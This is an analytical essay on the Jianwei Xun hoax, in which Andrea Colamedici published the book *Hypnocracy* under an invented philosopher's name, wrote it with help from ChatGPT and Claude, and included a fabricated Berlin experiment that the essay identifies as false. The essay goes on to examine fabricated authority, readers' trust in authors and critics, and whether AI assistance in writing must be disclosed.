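# The Jianwei Xun Case and the Debate over Disclosing AI in Writing

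## The book, its invented author and the exposure

*Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy* in English) is a short philosophical essay on power in the digital age. The Italian press Tlon published it in the winter of 2024–25 under the name of Jianwei Xun, supposedly a young philosopher from Hong Kong. In April 2025 it emerged that Xun did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, a founder of Tlon who was credited in the book as its translator, had produced the text in dialogue with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Journalists, philosophers and publishers have since argued over the case, mostly about how far a text's credibility depends on its author and whether readers have a right to know that AI helped produce it.

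Colamedici hid both that the author was invented and that he had used AI, and the debate often treats the two as one. Either could have happened without the other, since a writer can invent a philosopher without using AI, or use ChatGPT and publish under their own name without disclosing it.

Colamedici, a philosopher and essayist born in Rome in 1987, teaches "prompt thinking" there, which means reasoning by way of the instructions people type into AI systems. He founded the publishing house Tlon with Maura Gancitano. In *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, a report for the Spanish newspaper El País, Limón (2025) quotes his description of the house as an attempt to return philosophy to "dialogue and human encounter". Tlon is also the name of an imaginary world in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, invented by a secret society, that slowly takes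 over the real one. The publisher's web page for the book, *Hypnocracy* (Tlon, 2025), lists it in a series called Hrönir, after the objects in the same story that come into being because somebody expects to find them.

### The thesis

Hypnocracy, in the book's sense, is rule by multiplying stories until people lose any fixed point, rather than by suppressing truth. The opening pages, which the Italian literary site Nazione Indiana published in advance as *IPNOCRAZIA. Trump, Musk e la nuova architettura della realtà* (2024), argue that power now works mainly through repetition and rhythm rather than laws and commands. Crisis and calm alternate, much as a hypnotist varies the voice, and this keeps the public in a state of controlled instability. Too much information wears down people's attention until they become open to suggestion. Alternative realities are introduced gradually, with familiar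 details that make them acceptable. The case studies are Donald Trump and Elon Musk, "architects of reality" whose influence comes from their hold on perception more than from the institutions they control. Some of the vocabulary is new. "Algorithmic edging" is the way platforms promise a satisfaction and keep postponing it, and "perceptual sovereignty" is a person's ability to keep some independence of perception despite this. The book advises readers to learn to move between incompatible versions of reality without losing their own judgement, and to resist from the system's cracks rather than head on. It does not recommend exposing the lie, because a promise to unveil the truth would itself be hypnocratic.

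### A philosopher from Hong Kong

Xun's biography varied slightly between sources. The version Limón attributes to Colamedici described him as a philosopher and media theorist working between critical theory, digital studies and philosophy of mind. It called *Hypnocracy* the first of his books to reach Italian, which implies there were others, but Tlon's announcement on Nazione Indiana called it his debut. On Academia.edu, a network where researchers share papers, he was a "cultural analyst" who had studied political philosophy and media at "Dublin University" and then spent years advising global institutions on strategic narratives. The Dublin studies were about the only detail anywhere in his biography that an outsider could have checked with a phone call. His own website gave Berlin as his home. Terzogiornale, an Italian site, also mentions a Wikipedia page and a set of publications. According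 to a press article reproduced in the Universidad de Granada's *Debate ético tras un libro de filosofía creado con IA*, even Xun's portrait was AI-generated.

Tlon presented the book as a translation from English by Colamedici, who signed a "translator's note" at the front. In it he wrote that he had immediately sensed he had something rare before him, and reported that some people already considered Xun the heir of Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation, and others the heir of Byung-Chul Han, the Korean-born philosopher who writes in German on digital life. Colamedici had made the book himself, but the note let him vouch for it as an apparently independent second person, which goes well beyond hiding its authorship behind a pseudonym. The note also contains a clue, since Colamedici pointed out that one of the very few admirable examples in the book was Italian. The example was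 Luther Blissett, a name that artists and activists in Italy shared in the 1990s, partly to plant false stories in the press.

Colamedici has since played down the invention, telling the Argentine newspaper El Cronista that he had made up no history for Xun and had never called him a university professor. He argued that Xun was only a name, an empty container into which people projected what they liked. He may be right about the professorship, but the biography, the Academia.edu profile and the translator's note contradict the rest of his account.

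### Publication and first readers

Sources disagree about when the book came out. OAIMA's copy of the WIRED story gives December 2024, while El Cronista gives 15 January 2025. The book was previewed in December and published in January. Tlon presented it as a "world preview" on 8 December 2024 at PLPL, the Rome fair for small and medium-sized publishers, and the announcement that day set 15 January as the release date. Tlon's own page dates publication to January 2024 and foreign coverage to "Spring 2024", a year too early. This must be a slip, since Tlon was still announcing the book as forthcoming in December 2024.

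The book quickly drew attention. El Cronista reports three reprints in a month and an interview with Xun in the French daily Le Figaro. On 14 February 2025 Gianluca Misuraca, who works on technology diplomacy, brought up hypnocracy at a roundtable on AI and democracy in Cannes. Two weeks later the Italian site Doppiozero published a warm review, *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia* (Cimatti, 2025), which introduced Xun as a media theorist born in Hong Kong. El País covered the Cannes discussion on 26 March, drawing on the book. The French review Le Grand Continent published Xun's reading of Trump's inauguration speech and gave him twenty pages of its print volume for an essay called "L'hypnocratie ou l'empire des fantasmes" (hypnocracy, or the empire of phantasms).

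Tlon's later account overstates this early success. It lists The New York Times, Le Monde and WIRED first among the publications that gave the book "immediate attention", but the headlines on the same page show that their articles, published after the exposure, were about the hidden AI or the nonexistent philosopher. The book already had a following among Italian, French and Spanish-speaking commentators before April 2025, but much of its international fame began with the scandal.

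### Who exposed Xun, and when

In the most widely reported version, Sabina Minardi, an editor at the Italian weekly L'Espresso, asked for an interview with Xun, didn't get one, kept investigating and found Colamedici. Limón and two Argentine papers, La Nación (2025) and La Voz, give this account. A story from the Spanish news agency EFE, which ran in Chile as El Austral de Osorno's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), adds that Minardi also had doubts about the writing. The agreement between these reports is weak evidence, because they trace back to L'Espresso.

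The exposure took place over a few days in April 2025. A reference list from the Rotterdam School of Management dates the first piece, an editorial by L'Espresso's director Emilio Carelli, to 3 April. Carelli gave the secret away by asking whether it really mattered that AI had co-created a book that had stirred up so much debate. On 4 April, Le Grand Continent published Gilles Gressani's conversation with "Jianwei Xun", titled "Who really is Jianwei Xun?" Minardi's own article went online on 7 April. El País ran Limón's report the same day and took down its piece of 26 March.

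In *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025), the announcement of a later event, Le Grand Continent says it revealed the philosopher's true identity in its own columns on 4 April. Its interview with Xun was certainly a first-hand source. In it, Xun describes himself as a "dispositif", or device, born of a dialogue between Colamedici and generative AI systems, and names Claude and ChatGPT. The entry for the interview in Ground News' *Who really is Jianwei Xun?* (2025) also credits the review with breaking the news that Friday, but it concerns only that article and doesn't establish who first exposed the affair as a whole. If the date of Carelli's editorial is right, L'Espresso published a day earlier. El Cronista, however, dates L'Espresso's revelation to 4 April, which would mean both published on the same day.

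The writer Laura Ruggeri says she had questioned Xun's existence earlier, in February, when the book was still gaining admirers. Doubting that an author exists is easier than showing who wrote the book, so her claim does not compete with the other two claims of having discovered that Colamedici wrote it. If she is right, at least one reader saw through part of the disguise without help.

Colamedici says he planned to reveal the truth himself. He told El Cronista that nobody had "discovered" him, that he had scheduled the revelation, and that Minardi had been in on the game since the end of December, which he said many people abroad failed to understand. Some of the evidence fits his account. Two magazines in two countries published the story within about a day of each other, one of them with his full cooperation. In Nazione Indiana's *Xun, Simone Pollo e l'Accademia come pratica reazionaria*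 (2025), Giorgiomaria Cornelio mentions answering questions at a presentation of the "Xun collective" at the Rome branch of the design school IED a few days before 9 April, an event that was probably arranged before the news broke. Capra, in *Filozofia* in 2026, also treats the book as an experiment from the start.

The part about Minardi is harder to accept as it stands. If she joined in late December, her failed attempts to reach Xun either belonged to the performance or fell in the three weeks or so after the preview of 8 December. The second possibility would reconcile the two accounts, since she could have asked for an interview, failed to get one, then learned the truth and agreed to wait. It would also mean that an editor at L'Espresso knew for three months that Xun was fictitious while other newspapers quoted him. Neither the EFE story nor Limón's report contains any hint of such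 an arrangement, and Tlon writes on its own page only that L'Espresso "revealed" the truth. Both sides also have reasons to prefer their own versions. Colamedici can defend the hoax as a work of art much more easily if he always meant to end it than if a reporter ended it for him, while L'Espresso benefits more from having investigated the hoax than from having taken part in it.

Colamedici probably both intended to reveal at some point that Xun was invented and helped stage the disclosure in April. The only evidence that Minardi had been involved since December is Colamedici's word. Even if his account is true, readers who bought the book between January and April could not have known that an explanation was coming.

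### Xun after April 2025

By 7 April somebody had rewritten Xun's website. The site now described the man from Hong Kong as a "distributed philosophical entity" that emerged in late 2024 from the interaction of human and artificial intelligence. The new text acknowledged that Xun was "initially introduced to the world" as a philosopher living in Berlin, and it named Colamedici and "advanced language models" as his makers. It rejected the label of pseudonym or fictional character in favour of "a new form of distributed authorship". The one sentence about the exposure said that Xun's true nature "was revealed in spring 2025" and that this had turned an experiment into "a genuine philosophical event". It did not mention L'Espresso. Limón noticed that the site still gave contact details for interviews and event appearances, and that the paper was still on Academia.edu.

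The rewriting changed what the name meant. Until April, "Jianwei Xun" had been the name of a person who did not exist. Afterwards it was Colamedici's name for his work with AI systems, so he could keep using it without repeating the original lie. Others accepted the new usage. In June 2025 Le Grand Continent announced a Paris evening that would open with a conversation between Jianwei Xun and Roberto Saviano, the author of *Gomorrah*, followed by a panel that included the philosophers Gloria Origgi and Daniel Andler. The fashion and art magazine Purple printed an essay, Xun (2025), in *hypnocracy*, for its autumn-winter issue. Its biographical note explained both how Xun had first been presented and the truth, so readers knew from the first lines what the Italian first edition had concealed.

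The book kept selling in new languages after the exposure. The Spanish edition, from the publisher Rosamerón, was on pre-sale when the scandal broke and came out that year at 118 pages. *El món de la postveritat* (Francesch Itxart, 2025), an essay in a Catalan history journal, lists Jianwei Xun as that edition's only author. The byline on Tlon's page is now "Jianwei Xun / Andrea Colamedici". A French edition followed, and Sutherland House, a Toronto publisher, issued the English one. On 28 January 2026 the Canadian magazine The Walrus ran an English text under Xun's name, and a second site, Unpublished, reposted it as *Trump Is the Greatest Hypnotist of Our Time*. The text opens with one of the hoax's inventions, an experiment in Berlin that never took place.

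Colamedici has also written a second book as Xun, a "critique of generative reason" whose Spanish title is *Pensar en prompts* (thinking in prompts). He presented the story at Congreso Futuro, Chile's annual forum on science and ideas, where he called himself an "enthusiastic apocalyptic". *Hipnocracia* (2026), in the Chilean news site El Mostrador, covered his appearance on 3 December 2026 and introduced him as the philosopher who had created a fictitious author with AI to warn of its dangers. Two years earlier, the announcement for the Rome fair had presented Trump and Musk as the danger and had not mentioned AI.

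## How an invented philosopher gained readers' and critics' trust

Fabricated authority is the credibility a text gains from invented credentials, people, studies or quotations. *Hypnocracy* had an invented author, supposedly born in Hong Kong with a degree from Dublin, and reported an invented experiment. The endorsements are harder to classify. Colamedici, as translator, faked one himself, but the other people who recommended or cited the book were real and apparently sincere.

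### What one critic owed to Xun

Cimatti reviewed the book for Doppiozero on 28 February 2025, about five weeks before the exposure. He found the thesis not really original, a postmodern version of Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* with something of Plato's cave in it. But the book won him over because it seemed "honest" and direct, qualities he attributed to its author's origins. Thinkers from the East may be in fashion, he suggested, because they come from a completely different culture and can discover with candour what the old world found out millennia ago and then forgot. He thought the epilogue, which proposes using collective trance as a way into new kinds of experience, was the most interesting part of the book and perhaps the clearest sign that Xun came from a world without Descartes' division between the thinking self and everything else.

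The epilogue actually came from a Roman philosopher and two American AI systems, so everything Cimatti wrote about the East is wrong. His view that the thesis is old doesn't depend on who wrote it, nor does his agreement that fact-checking fails because people inhabit separate realities rather than merely lacking correct information. Calling the book "honest" is still partly justified, since he seems to have meant that it had no illusions about the present, which doesn't require a real Xun. But the judgements that did depend on Xun being real were mostly the generous ones. For example, Cimatti excused the book's lack of originality because he thought it had an outsider's candour, and that excuse no longer applies.

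Colamedici had seen some of this risk. He told La Nación that he had thought about what it meant to invent a person with a particular cultural identity, and had tried to avoid stereotypes by making Xun an intercultural, hybrid figure. Judging by Cimatti's review, a name and a birthplace were enough for a reader to supply the stereotype himself. La Nación's own article, published a week or so after the exposure, described Xun as Korean, perhaps through confusion with Byung-Chul Han. In the comments on Victor Mair's post *Jianwei Xun* on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader defended pen names in general but objected to those that falsely suggest a minority heritage, because members of the minority feel exploited.

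### The Berlin experiment

The English text that Unpublished reposted from The Walrus begins with an account of a study at the Freie Universität Berlin. According to the text, researchers led by one Marcus Heidemann published a fake philosophical book in December 2023, *Die digitale Dämmerzustand* ("the digital twilight state"), under the name of Hiroshi Tanaka, an invented Japanese academic. The team wrote the book together, using AI for parts of it. They recruited thirty participants through a public call for an unspecified "social experiment", some to document how the story spread and others to help spread it. Over six months, critics reviewed the book, people argued about who Tanaka was, and academic papers cited him. The truth was then revealed at a public event. Some participants reportedly came to believe in Tanaka although they knew he was fictional.

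None of this happened. In a postscript, Colamedici admits that he invented Tanaka and his book, and writes that "Hypnocracy is the real Berlin experiment". The passage is close to a plan of his own hoax, with a fake Asian thinker, a text written partly by AI, reviews, citations and a final revelation. It also contains a mistake that any German speaker could have caught and that a Berlin research team would be unlikely to have printed. *Dämmerzustand* is masculine, so the title should begin with *Der*.

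The Walrus text presents the experiment as proof that truth now depends on networks of meaning that validate themselves, and later uses it to support a claim about AI. According to the text, people who talk to a chatbot fall into a "meta-trance" that deepens with their awareness of the machine, much as the participants believed in Tanaka despite what they knew. The text includes no other research, and its remaining examples, such as QAnon and the Covid-19 pandemic, are interpretations of familiar events. Readers encounter the study as fact and learn the truth about it only in the postscript, after the argument is over.

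Cimatti searched online for the experiment, found nothing, and told his readers that neither Heidemann nor Tanaka seemed to exist. He thought Xun was teasing the reader and asking not to be believed, since a book that denies any objective point of view can't claim one for itself. He was right that somebody was playing with the reader, but he never doubted that Xun was real, and went on to discuss Xun's cultural background. In an ordinary work of sociology, a missing experiment would count against the author, but the theory of *Hypnocracy* gave a sympathetic critic a reason to count it in the author's favour.

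### How the endorsements accumulated

Tlon and its "translator" vouched for Xun first. On 26 January 2025 Le Grand Continent published his essay on hypnocracy online, which gave him the backing of a serious review with no stake in the book. Misuraca then brought the idea to Cannes. According to Limón, Cecilia Danesi, a researcher at the Pontifical University of Salamanca who attended the roundtable, also took up the book's concepts. El País's 26 March article drew on Misuraca and Danesi, parts of the book, and recent research that included a ten-country survey by the Technical University of Munich and the University of Oxford, so readers of a national newspaper met the invented philosopher alongside real research. At each stage, people could assume that someone earlier had checked that Xun existed, but the publisher, who was best placed to know, was deceiving them.

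Academics also cited Xun early, though less substantially than later reports suggested. In his editorial for L'Espresso, Emilio Carelli wrote that academics from HEC Paris, the French business school, had cited the book "in their scientific articles". The text that fits this description is *AI and Democracy* (Algan, 2025), a policy note on a hundred initiatives, prepared for that year's AI summit in Paris. HEC Paris' *AI Must Be Governed Democratically to Preserve Our Future* (2025) credits the note to the economist Yann Algan and to Gilles Babinet. One section takes its heading, "AI and hypnocracy", from Xun and opens with a long quotation from him, but the footnote cites his essay in Le Grand Continent, not the book. The section's evidence comes from other authorities, such as Daniel Kahneman on fast and slow thinking and Jonathan Haidt on teenagers and social media, and not from Xun.

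The citation is real, but it refers to the essay and appears in a policy note rather than a scientific article. Carelli's exaggeration matters because he relied partly on the HEC academics to justify asking whether the AI's role mattered at all.

The term "hypnocracy" also began to spread without Xun's name attached. HEC Paris's summary of the note explains the term but doesn't mention him. Colamedici told La Nación that political commentators were applying it to Trump, Giorgia Meloni and Javier Milei, and that the French Wiktionary had added it.

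Claims about sales are harder to check. Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, calls the book "an immediate bestseller" but gives no figure. El Cronista also used the word in the title of its article *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, which reported three reprints in a month. According to the EFE story in El Austral de Osorno, the book had already been presented as "book of the year" in January. Mair wrote on Language Log only that it had sold "thousands of copies", which is too vague to show whether it was a bestseller. Colamedici told La Nación that the first printing was of 70 numbered copies. If the three reprints followed that printing, they may be weak evidence of demand.

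### Testing the argument about trust

The case lends itself to a general argument about trust, which runs as follows:

1. Readers cannot check most of what they read, so they rely on authors.
2. They rely on critics and editors to vet those authors.
3. With *Hypnocracy*, neither safeguard worked.
4. AI makes authors like Xun cheap to produce, so there will be more of them.

Readers do depend on authors, though partly out of habit. Cooley, in *Authored Intelligence* (2025), explains this with Michel Foucault's idea of the "author-function". On this account, an author's name identifies a person, but it also groups texts together, establishes who owns them and who must answer for them, and shapes what readers expect. Cooley compares such names to brands, and notes that few people care who compiles a page of Google results. Readers of *Hypnocracy* could judge much of it without help, since most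 of it is interpretation. But the Berlin experiment was a factual claim, and anyone with a question about it needed a person to ask. Most readers didn't check this claim, which mattered most, but to say they "cannot" is too strong, since Cimatti's search probably took minutes.

Critics' attention to the book was weaker evidence that its author existed than it looks, because reviewers judge texts and don't normally check with universities that an author studied there. A commenter on Language Log asked why the intellectuals who discussed the book had not done the usual academic checks. They certainly should have looked for the experiment, but reviewers normally rely on the publisher, which signs the contract and pays the royalties, to know that the author exists. That safeguard fails when the publisher is dishonest, whether or not AI is involved.

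The safeguards in this case worked badly but did not fail completely. L'Espresso published the truth less than three months after the book reached the shops, though Colamedici's claim to have scheduled the disclosure makes it uncertain how much credit the press deserves. Cimatti's review, which reported the failed search, was online for nearly four weeks before El País ran its article, and apparently nobody acted on it. The problem was easy to find, but Cimatti treated it as a literary device, and the people who cited Xun afterwards either missed the review or read it the same way.

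Hoaxers managed for a long time without AI, which is said to make invented authors easy to create. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* and then revealed the hoax himself. Sokal's real name and university lent credibility to the nonsense, whereas Colamedici says he believes what he published under an invented name. The activists behind Luther Blissett also worked without a language model. Another commenter on Language Log mentioned Carmen Mola, a Spanish novelist whom readers believed to be a woman until three men came to collect the author's literary prize in 2021.

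Colamedici's description of his method doesn't suggest that AI saved him much effort. He told La Nación that he started with reflections from his earlier books, asked Claude and ChatGPT to attack them, and set the two systems' answers against each other over long conversations. Keeping the style consistent was one of the main difficulties. MOW's *Truffa o genialata*, an Italian defence of the book, insists that Colamedici wrote it, with the AI as a slightly distorting mirror, probably vaster and more encyclopaedic than he was. The publishing house, the launch at the Rome fair and the translator's note were all human work. In *AI can trick you, warns book, hid AI's help writing it* (2025), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the center's director, law professor Jonathan Zittrain, describes the affair without mentioning AI, calling it a piece of performance art, "or simply marketing, that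 involved using a pen name".

The case is therefore poor evidence that AI makes it easier to invent a philosopher, although that claim is probably true. Somebody with none of Colamedici's training can now ask a model for a 118-page essay, a plausible biography and a portrait of a nonexistent person. It is still hard to get a reputable publisher to lie about having met the author, but Colamedici already owned one.

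AI would also make a difference if readers couldn't recognise its prose. Capra cites a 2023 study by Casal and Kessler for the view that even experienced linguists can't tell AI-generated text from human writing. One study is weak support for such a strong conclusion, and both the models and people's familiarity with them have changed a great deal since then. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. Minardi reportedly had doubts about the writing of *Hypnocracy*. One commenter on Language Log said that any AI text longer than a few phrases "smells", and wondered why the book's translators had noticed nothing. He suggested that if they really hadn't, perhaps Colamedici had written it himself. In March 2026, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here and nobody knows what to do*, Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel after people online accused its author of using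 AI. The author denied it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, which suggests that the accusers had noticed something real.

Even a reader who could always recognize AI prose could not have told from the style that Xun was invented, because a real philosopher in Berlin could have used ChatGPT. Cimatti found the invented evidence without suspecting AI. Looking up names and studies is a more reliable way to catch fabricated authority than judging the style, which detects a different kind of deception. Readers used this method again in 2026, when they found invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book about truth and AI.

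### Whether the ideas earned their reception

Defenders of the book reply that all this concerns only how it was presented. They argue that people took up the idea of hypnocracy because it described something they recognised, and that it describes it just as well now that Xun is known to be invented. Colamedici told La Nación that the revelation had strengthened his theses, and that it would hurt him if people who had valued them now rejected them merely because a "collective" of different intelligences had produced them.

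Mammini and Giaccone (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Recensioni*, their review in *Ipnosi*, the journal of the Italian hypnosis society. They discuss the book as Xun's, promise to tell the truth about it at the end, and disclose only there that he never existed. They praise its vocabulary, its dense and aphoristic style, and its reading of Trump and Musk as successes of a new hypnotic way of communicating rather than failures of reason. They object that the theory explains so much that it seems dogmatic and oversimplifies a complex reality, and that its techniques of resistance demand more self-awareness than most people have. But they think the exposure gave the book more weight. They compare it to the Banksy picture that partly shredded itself after its sale at Sotheby's in 2018, and conclude that *Hypnocracy* is a "false" book that tells the truth.

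The review's praise for the book's vocabulary and style holds up, because neither depends on Xun being a real philosopher. Its claim that the exposure made the book a proof of the processes it describes is much weaker. The review doesn't mention the Berlin experiment, which was part of the case for the book's ideas. Readers who thought better of the theory because they believed a university had tested it were misled about the theory as well as its author. The experiment would be just as false if Colamedici had written every word himself, so withdrawing that trust has nothing to do with the prejudice against AI that his complaint implies.

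The hoax cannot take the experiment's place either. It did show that a fictional thinker can collect reviews and citations within weeks. But the book's thesis is that algorithms keep whole populations in a permanent trance, and Xun's reputation spread largely through a book fair, a review, a conference and a newspaper, which are much older channels. The people who believed in him had trusted a publisher. A theory that gains from being exposed is also too convenient. The book describes this trick when it accuses Trump and Musk of turning "every criticism into confirmation, every unmasking into proof of authenticity".

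Writers can use the book's ideas without relying on its invented author, as Francesch Itxart does in writing after the exposure. He calls the book one of the most recent studies of its subject and tells readers at once that its philosopher doesn't exist. He takes from it an account of how power creates parallel realities, but concludes that we probably don't live in a hypnocracy.

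## Whether the AI's part had to be credited

### What Colamedici and the models did

Colamedici calls his method "maieutic", after Socrates, who compared his own questioning to a midwife's work. In the postscript to the text that Unpublished reposted, he writes that he put questions to Claude and ChatGPT, disputed their answers, suggested connections and had them criticize his own text. He describes his role as interlocutor, editor and "conceptual director". The models drew on his earlier books, on which he says he had "trained" them. He probably means that he gave them the books as input, since using these systems through a chat window doesn't retrain them.

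A Rotterdam School of Management blog post on the case reports that Colamedici "estimates" that AI generated about 40% of the early drafts, which he then selected from, merged and refined. The post cites El País and Le Grand Continent for other statements about his method but gives no source for this figure.

Even if he did say it, the figure describes drafts, not the printed book. Editing could have lowered the share, or raised it if he later asked a model to rewrite passages. It also isn't clear what the percentage counts, because a paragraph that Colamedici outlined and Claude phrased could count as human or AI writing. The same post calls the book an "AI-generated text", although by its own number most of the early wording was human. On Language Log, Victor Mair went further and wrote that two AI platforms had "authored" it. At the other extreme, MOW claims that the book is simply Colamedici's.

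The conversation logs could show who first proposed "algorithmic edging", how much the models' criticism changed the text, and whether Colamedici or a model thought up the Berlin experiment. The wrong article in the experiment's German title suggests a person did, since both systems write good German, but this is a guess. Even complete logs would not include anything Colamedici rewrote outside the chat.

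The origin of the book's ideas is easier to check than the origin of its wording, because Colamedici's earlier books are in print. MOW maintains that anyone who had followed Tlon over the years already knew the ideas, and that Byung-Chul Han's *The Crisis of Narration* contains similar ones. It found little new in the book apart from the AI device and the punchier, more militant style. If MOW is right, the models contributed less to the thesis than the talk of a new kind of thinker implies.

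### Four versions of the same book

Suppose that Tlon had published the same text, word for word, in four different ways.

| Version | What readers would wrongly believe about its origin | Who would answer for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by Colamedici, AI disclosed | Nothing | Colamedici and Tlon |
| Signed by Colamedici, AI hidden | That he wrote it without AI | Colamedici and Tlon |
| Signed by Xun, AI disclosed | That a philosopher from Hong Kong wrote it with AI and Colamedici translated it | Tlon, and apparently Xun, who cannot |
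| Signed by Xun, AI hidden (the actual first edition) | That a philosopher from Hong Kong wrote it without AI and Colamedici translated it | Tlon, and apparently Xun, who cannot |

The Berlin experiment is false in all four cases. If Colamedici had signed the book, a reader who searched for the study and found nothing could have written to him, and he would have had to reply or be seen to ignore the letter. With Xun as the author, the reader would have been writing to a man who didn't exist. The letter might also have gone to Sarah Horowitz, a literary agent who, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, was invented by Colamedici to deal with journalists and publishers.

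If the book had still been signed by Xun but had credited ChatGPT and Claude on the first page, it would have satisfied anyone who objected only to the hidden AI. The note would not have corrected the more consequential false beliefs about the book's author. Cimatti could still have attributed its candour to the East, and Le Figaro could still have interviewed a nonexistent philosopher.

If Colamedici had published under his own name without disclosing the AI, he would have done less harm, but still some. Language models sometimes invent studies and references, so a reader who knew about the AI would have had an extra reason to look up the Berlin researchers. Readers might also have given Colamedici too much credit for the style, which would matter to a prize jury but has no bearing on whether social media put people in a trance.

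### A pen name or an invented person

Many of the disagreements about the case come from treating these versions as one. Peter Cyrus, a commenter on Language Log, pointed out that Lewis Carroll and Mark Twain didn't exist either, and asked whether people objected to the pseudonym, the collaboration, the AI or the intent to deceive. Mair replied that AI's participation made Xun different from a pseudonym. But a writer who uses ChatGPT and signs with a made-up name, without inventing a life story, is still using a pen name. And Xun, with his Hong Kong birth, Dublin studies and translator, would have been an invented person even if Colamedici had typed every word himself.

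Another commenter, Gregory Kusnick, argued that Colamedici was for practical purposes the author and Xun his pseudonym, and that the AI tools were irrelevant to attribution. He is right that Colamedici was the author, but too lenient about the pseudonym. Philip Anderson more usefully asked, in the same thread, when a false name becomes a fake identity. He thought that it matters little in fiction but may matter in "a work that really claims to be true". *Hypnocracy* reported an experiment as fact and came with a witness who claimed to have discovered its author, so by Anderson's distinction Xun was a fake identity.

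Jonathan Zittrain's comment about marketing under a pen name, which the Berkman Klein Center quotes, is lenient in the same way. MOW accepts the marketing charge and does not object to the practice. Marketing under a pen name is usually fine, but a publisher that promotes a book with a false account of its author misdescribes what it sells.

Mair also asked who is morally and legally responsible for the book, whether anyone had falsely attributed its authorship and whether there had been fraud. These are fair questions, but he made them look harder than they are by assuming that non-humans had written it. Colamedici decided what went into the book and his company published it, regardless of how many of the sentences came from Claude.

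Colamedici rejects the word pseudonym. The Rotterdam School of Management quotes him describing Xun as an "emergent form of authorship" and a "third space" where human and artificial cognition meet. The note that Purple printed with Xun's essay makes a stronger claim, that Xun produces ways of thinking that neither a human nor an AI could produce alone. Supporting that claim would require comparing Xun's work with the books Colamedici wrote without AI and with what the same models produce for other people. The limited evidence available suggests otherwise. MOW found the ideas familiar, and Colamedici told El País that the book "said things that I myself believe in and have produced". He can't easily claim both that the ideas were already his and that they needed a new kind of author.

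Le Grand Continent announced a June 2025 debate with the philosophers Anne Alombert and Gloria Origgi and the sociologist Gisèle Sapiro on the panel. In the announcement, the journal named the text's human author, but three paragraphs later asked whether the absence of a human author made the hypothesis of hypnocracy even more accurate. Even a text without a human author would show only that a machine can write persuasively about hypnosis by media, not that such hypnosis takes place.

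In L'Espresso, Emilio Carelli asked the more modest question of whether the AI's part really mattered. For the interpretive parts of the book it mostly doesn't, since a reader can weigh an argument about Trump's rhetoric without knowing who made it. But Carelli asked only about the AI, so he defended a milder concealment than hiding that the philosopher was invented. People gave the theses a hearing partly because they thought a real philosopher had written them, and the invented experiment gave readers a reason to believe them.

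### Whether the demonstration needed the deception

Colamedici's main defence is that the book had to deceive people to show them how deception works. In his postscript he writes that he wanted a fictitious author "whose existence would be constructed through the very mechanisms" that the book describes. He told The New York Times that he had tried to create "a performance" to warn against "cognitive apathy", which can set in when people delegate their thinking to machines and stop using their own judgement (reproduced on the blog Delight Springs in *A.I. Can Trick You*, 2025).

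Inventing Xun and hiding the AI were two different demonstrations. Inventing Xun could show how someone who doesn't exist gains a reputation, but not the danger of delegating thought to a machine, because readers believed they were reading a person's work. Only Colamedici could have delegated any thinking to AI, and he insists that he didn't. Hiding the AI makes more sense as a blind test, though that would have worked just as well with Colamedici's name on the cover. People who know that a machine helped with a text may dismiss it unread.

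Critics in Italy objected within days. Nazione Indiana quotes the philosopher Simone Pollo, who called the operation "intellectually poor and morally deplorable" but allowed that an imposture can have value if it unmasks and criticises some form of power. In the comments, Ornella Tajani asked which power this imposture had unmasked, and answered that it seemed to have used the power of AI mainly to sell books. Capra's bibliography lists further attacks with accusatory titles. MicroMega published "Hypnotised by Hypnocracy". On 11 April 2025, G. Pellegrino published "The Abuse of Cultural Power" in the newsletter Appunti and a comment in the newspaper Domani. According to its headline, the Domani comment argued that the book denounces Trump's manipulations but risks playing his game. That charge has some force on the book's own terms, because if power now works by multiplying stories, a publisher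 who adds a false philosopher and a false university study is multiplying them too.

Giorgiomaria Cornelio answered Pollo in the same Nazione Indiana article. He isn't neutral, since MOW names him as a young Tlon author involved in the project. He called Pollo's stance reactionary and a defence of the academy's entrenched position, and pointed out that many academic papers contain undeclared AI text. That is true, but those papers have real authors whom a journal can question, and undeclared AI in research hardly justifies more of it elsewhere. He replied to Tajani that a work like Xun can function as criticism even while it manipulates people and borrows the strategies of power, as performance artists have done for decades. It can, but Tajani had asked what this particular work criticised. Sokal's hoax specifically targeted the editors who accepted his article, while Colamedici's caught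 Cimatti, an editor or two and some conference speakers because they trusted a publisher, as people ordinarily do.

Capra offers the most elaborate defence. He approaches the case through alienation, in which something people have made turns into a power over them. He argues that the book scandalised people because AI reproduces the creative process itself, "not the body but the soul of writing", whereas printing copied finished texts. He concedes that a text warning against algorithmic manipulation betrays its purpose when it is written with algorithms, but he thinks its effect redeems it, because the affair made people reflect critically on AI. He borrows Martin Heidegger's term for the right attitude, *Gelassenheit*, which means letting go of the urge to treat everything as a means, and sees an example of it in Colamedici's playful experiment. Yet earlier in the same article he cites *Hypnocracy*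 as an example of technology used uncritically, because an essay meant to make readers more critical was itself produced without critical thought. This is hard to reconcile with his defence of the book, and it also conflicts with Colamedici's account of using the models to criticise his text.

Capra illustrates his view with a story from the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist book. A craftsman presents King Mu with an automaton that performs so well that it makes advances to the king's concubines. The king orders both executed. The terrified craftsman takes the machine apart to show the leather, wood and glue inside, and the king is enchanted. For Capra, people who were shocked by *Hypnocracy* resemble the angry king. But the craftsman revealed how his machine worked as soon as there was trouble, while Colamedici concealed how his book was made for about three months. The reflection that Capra values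 began only after the truth came out, so it supports disclosure better than concealment. Anyone who bought the book in January and missed the news in April was deceived without being prompted to reflect on it.

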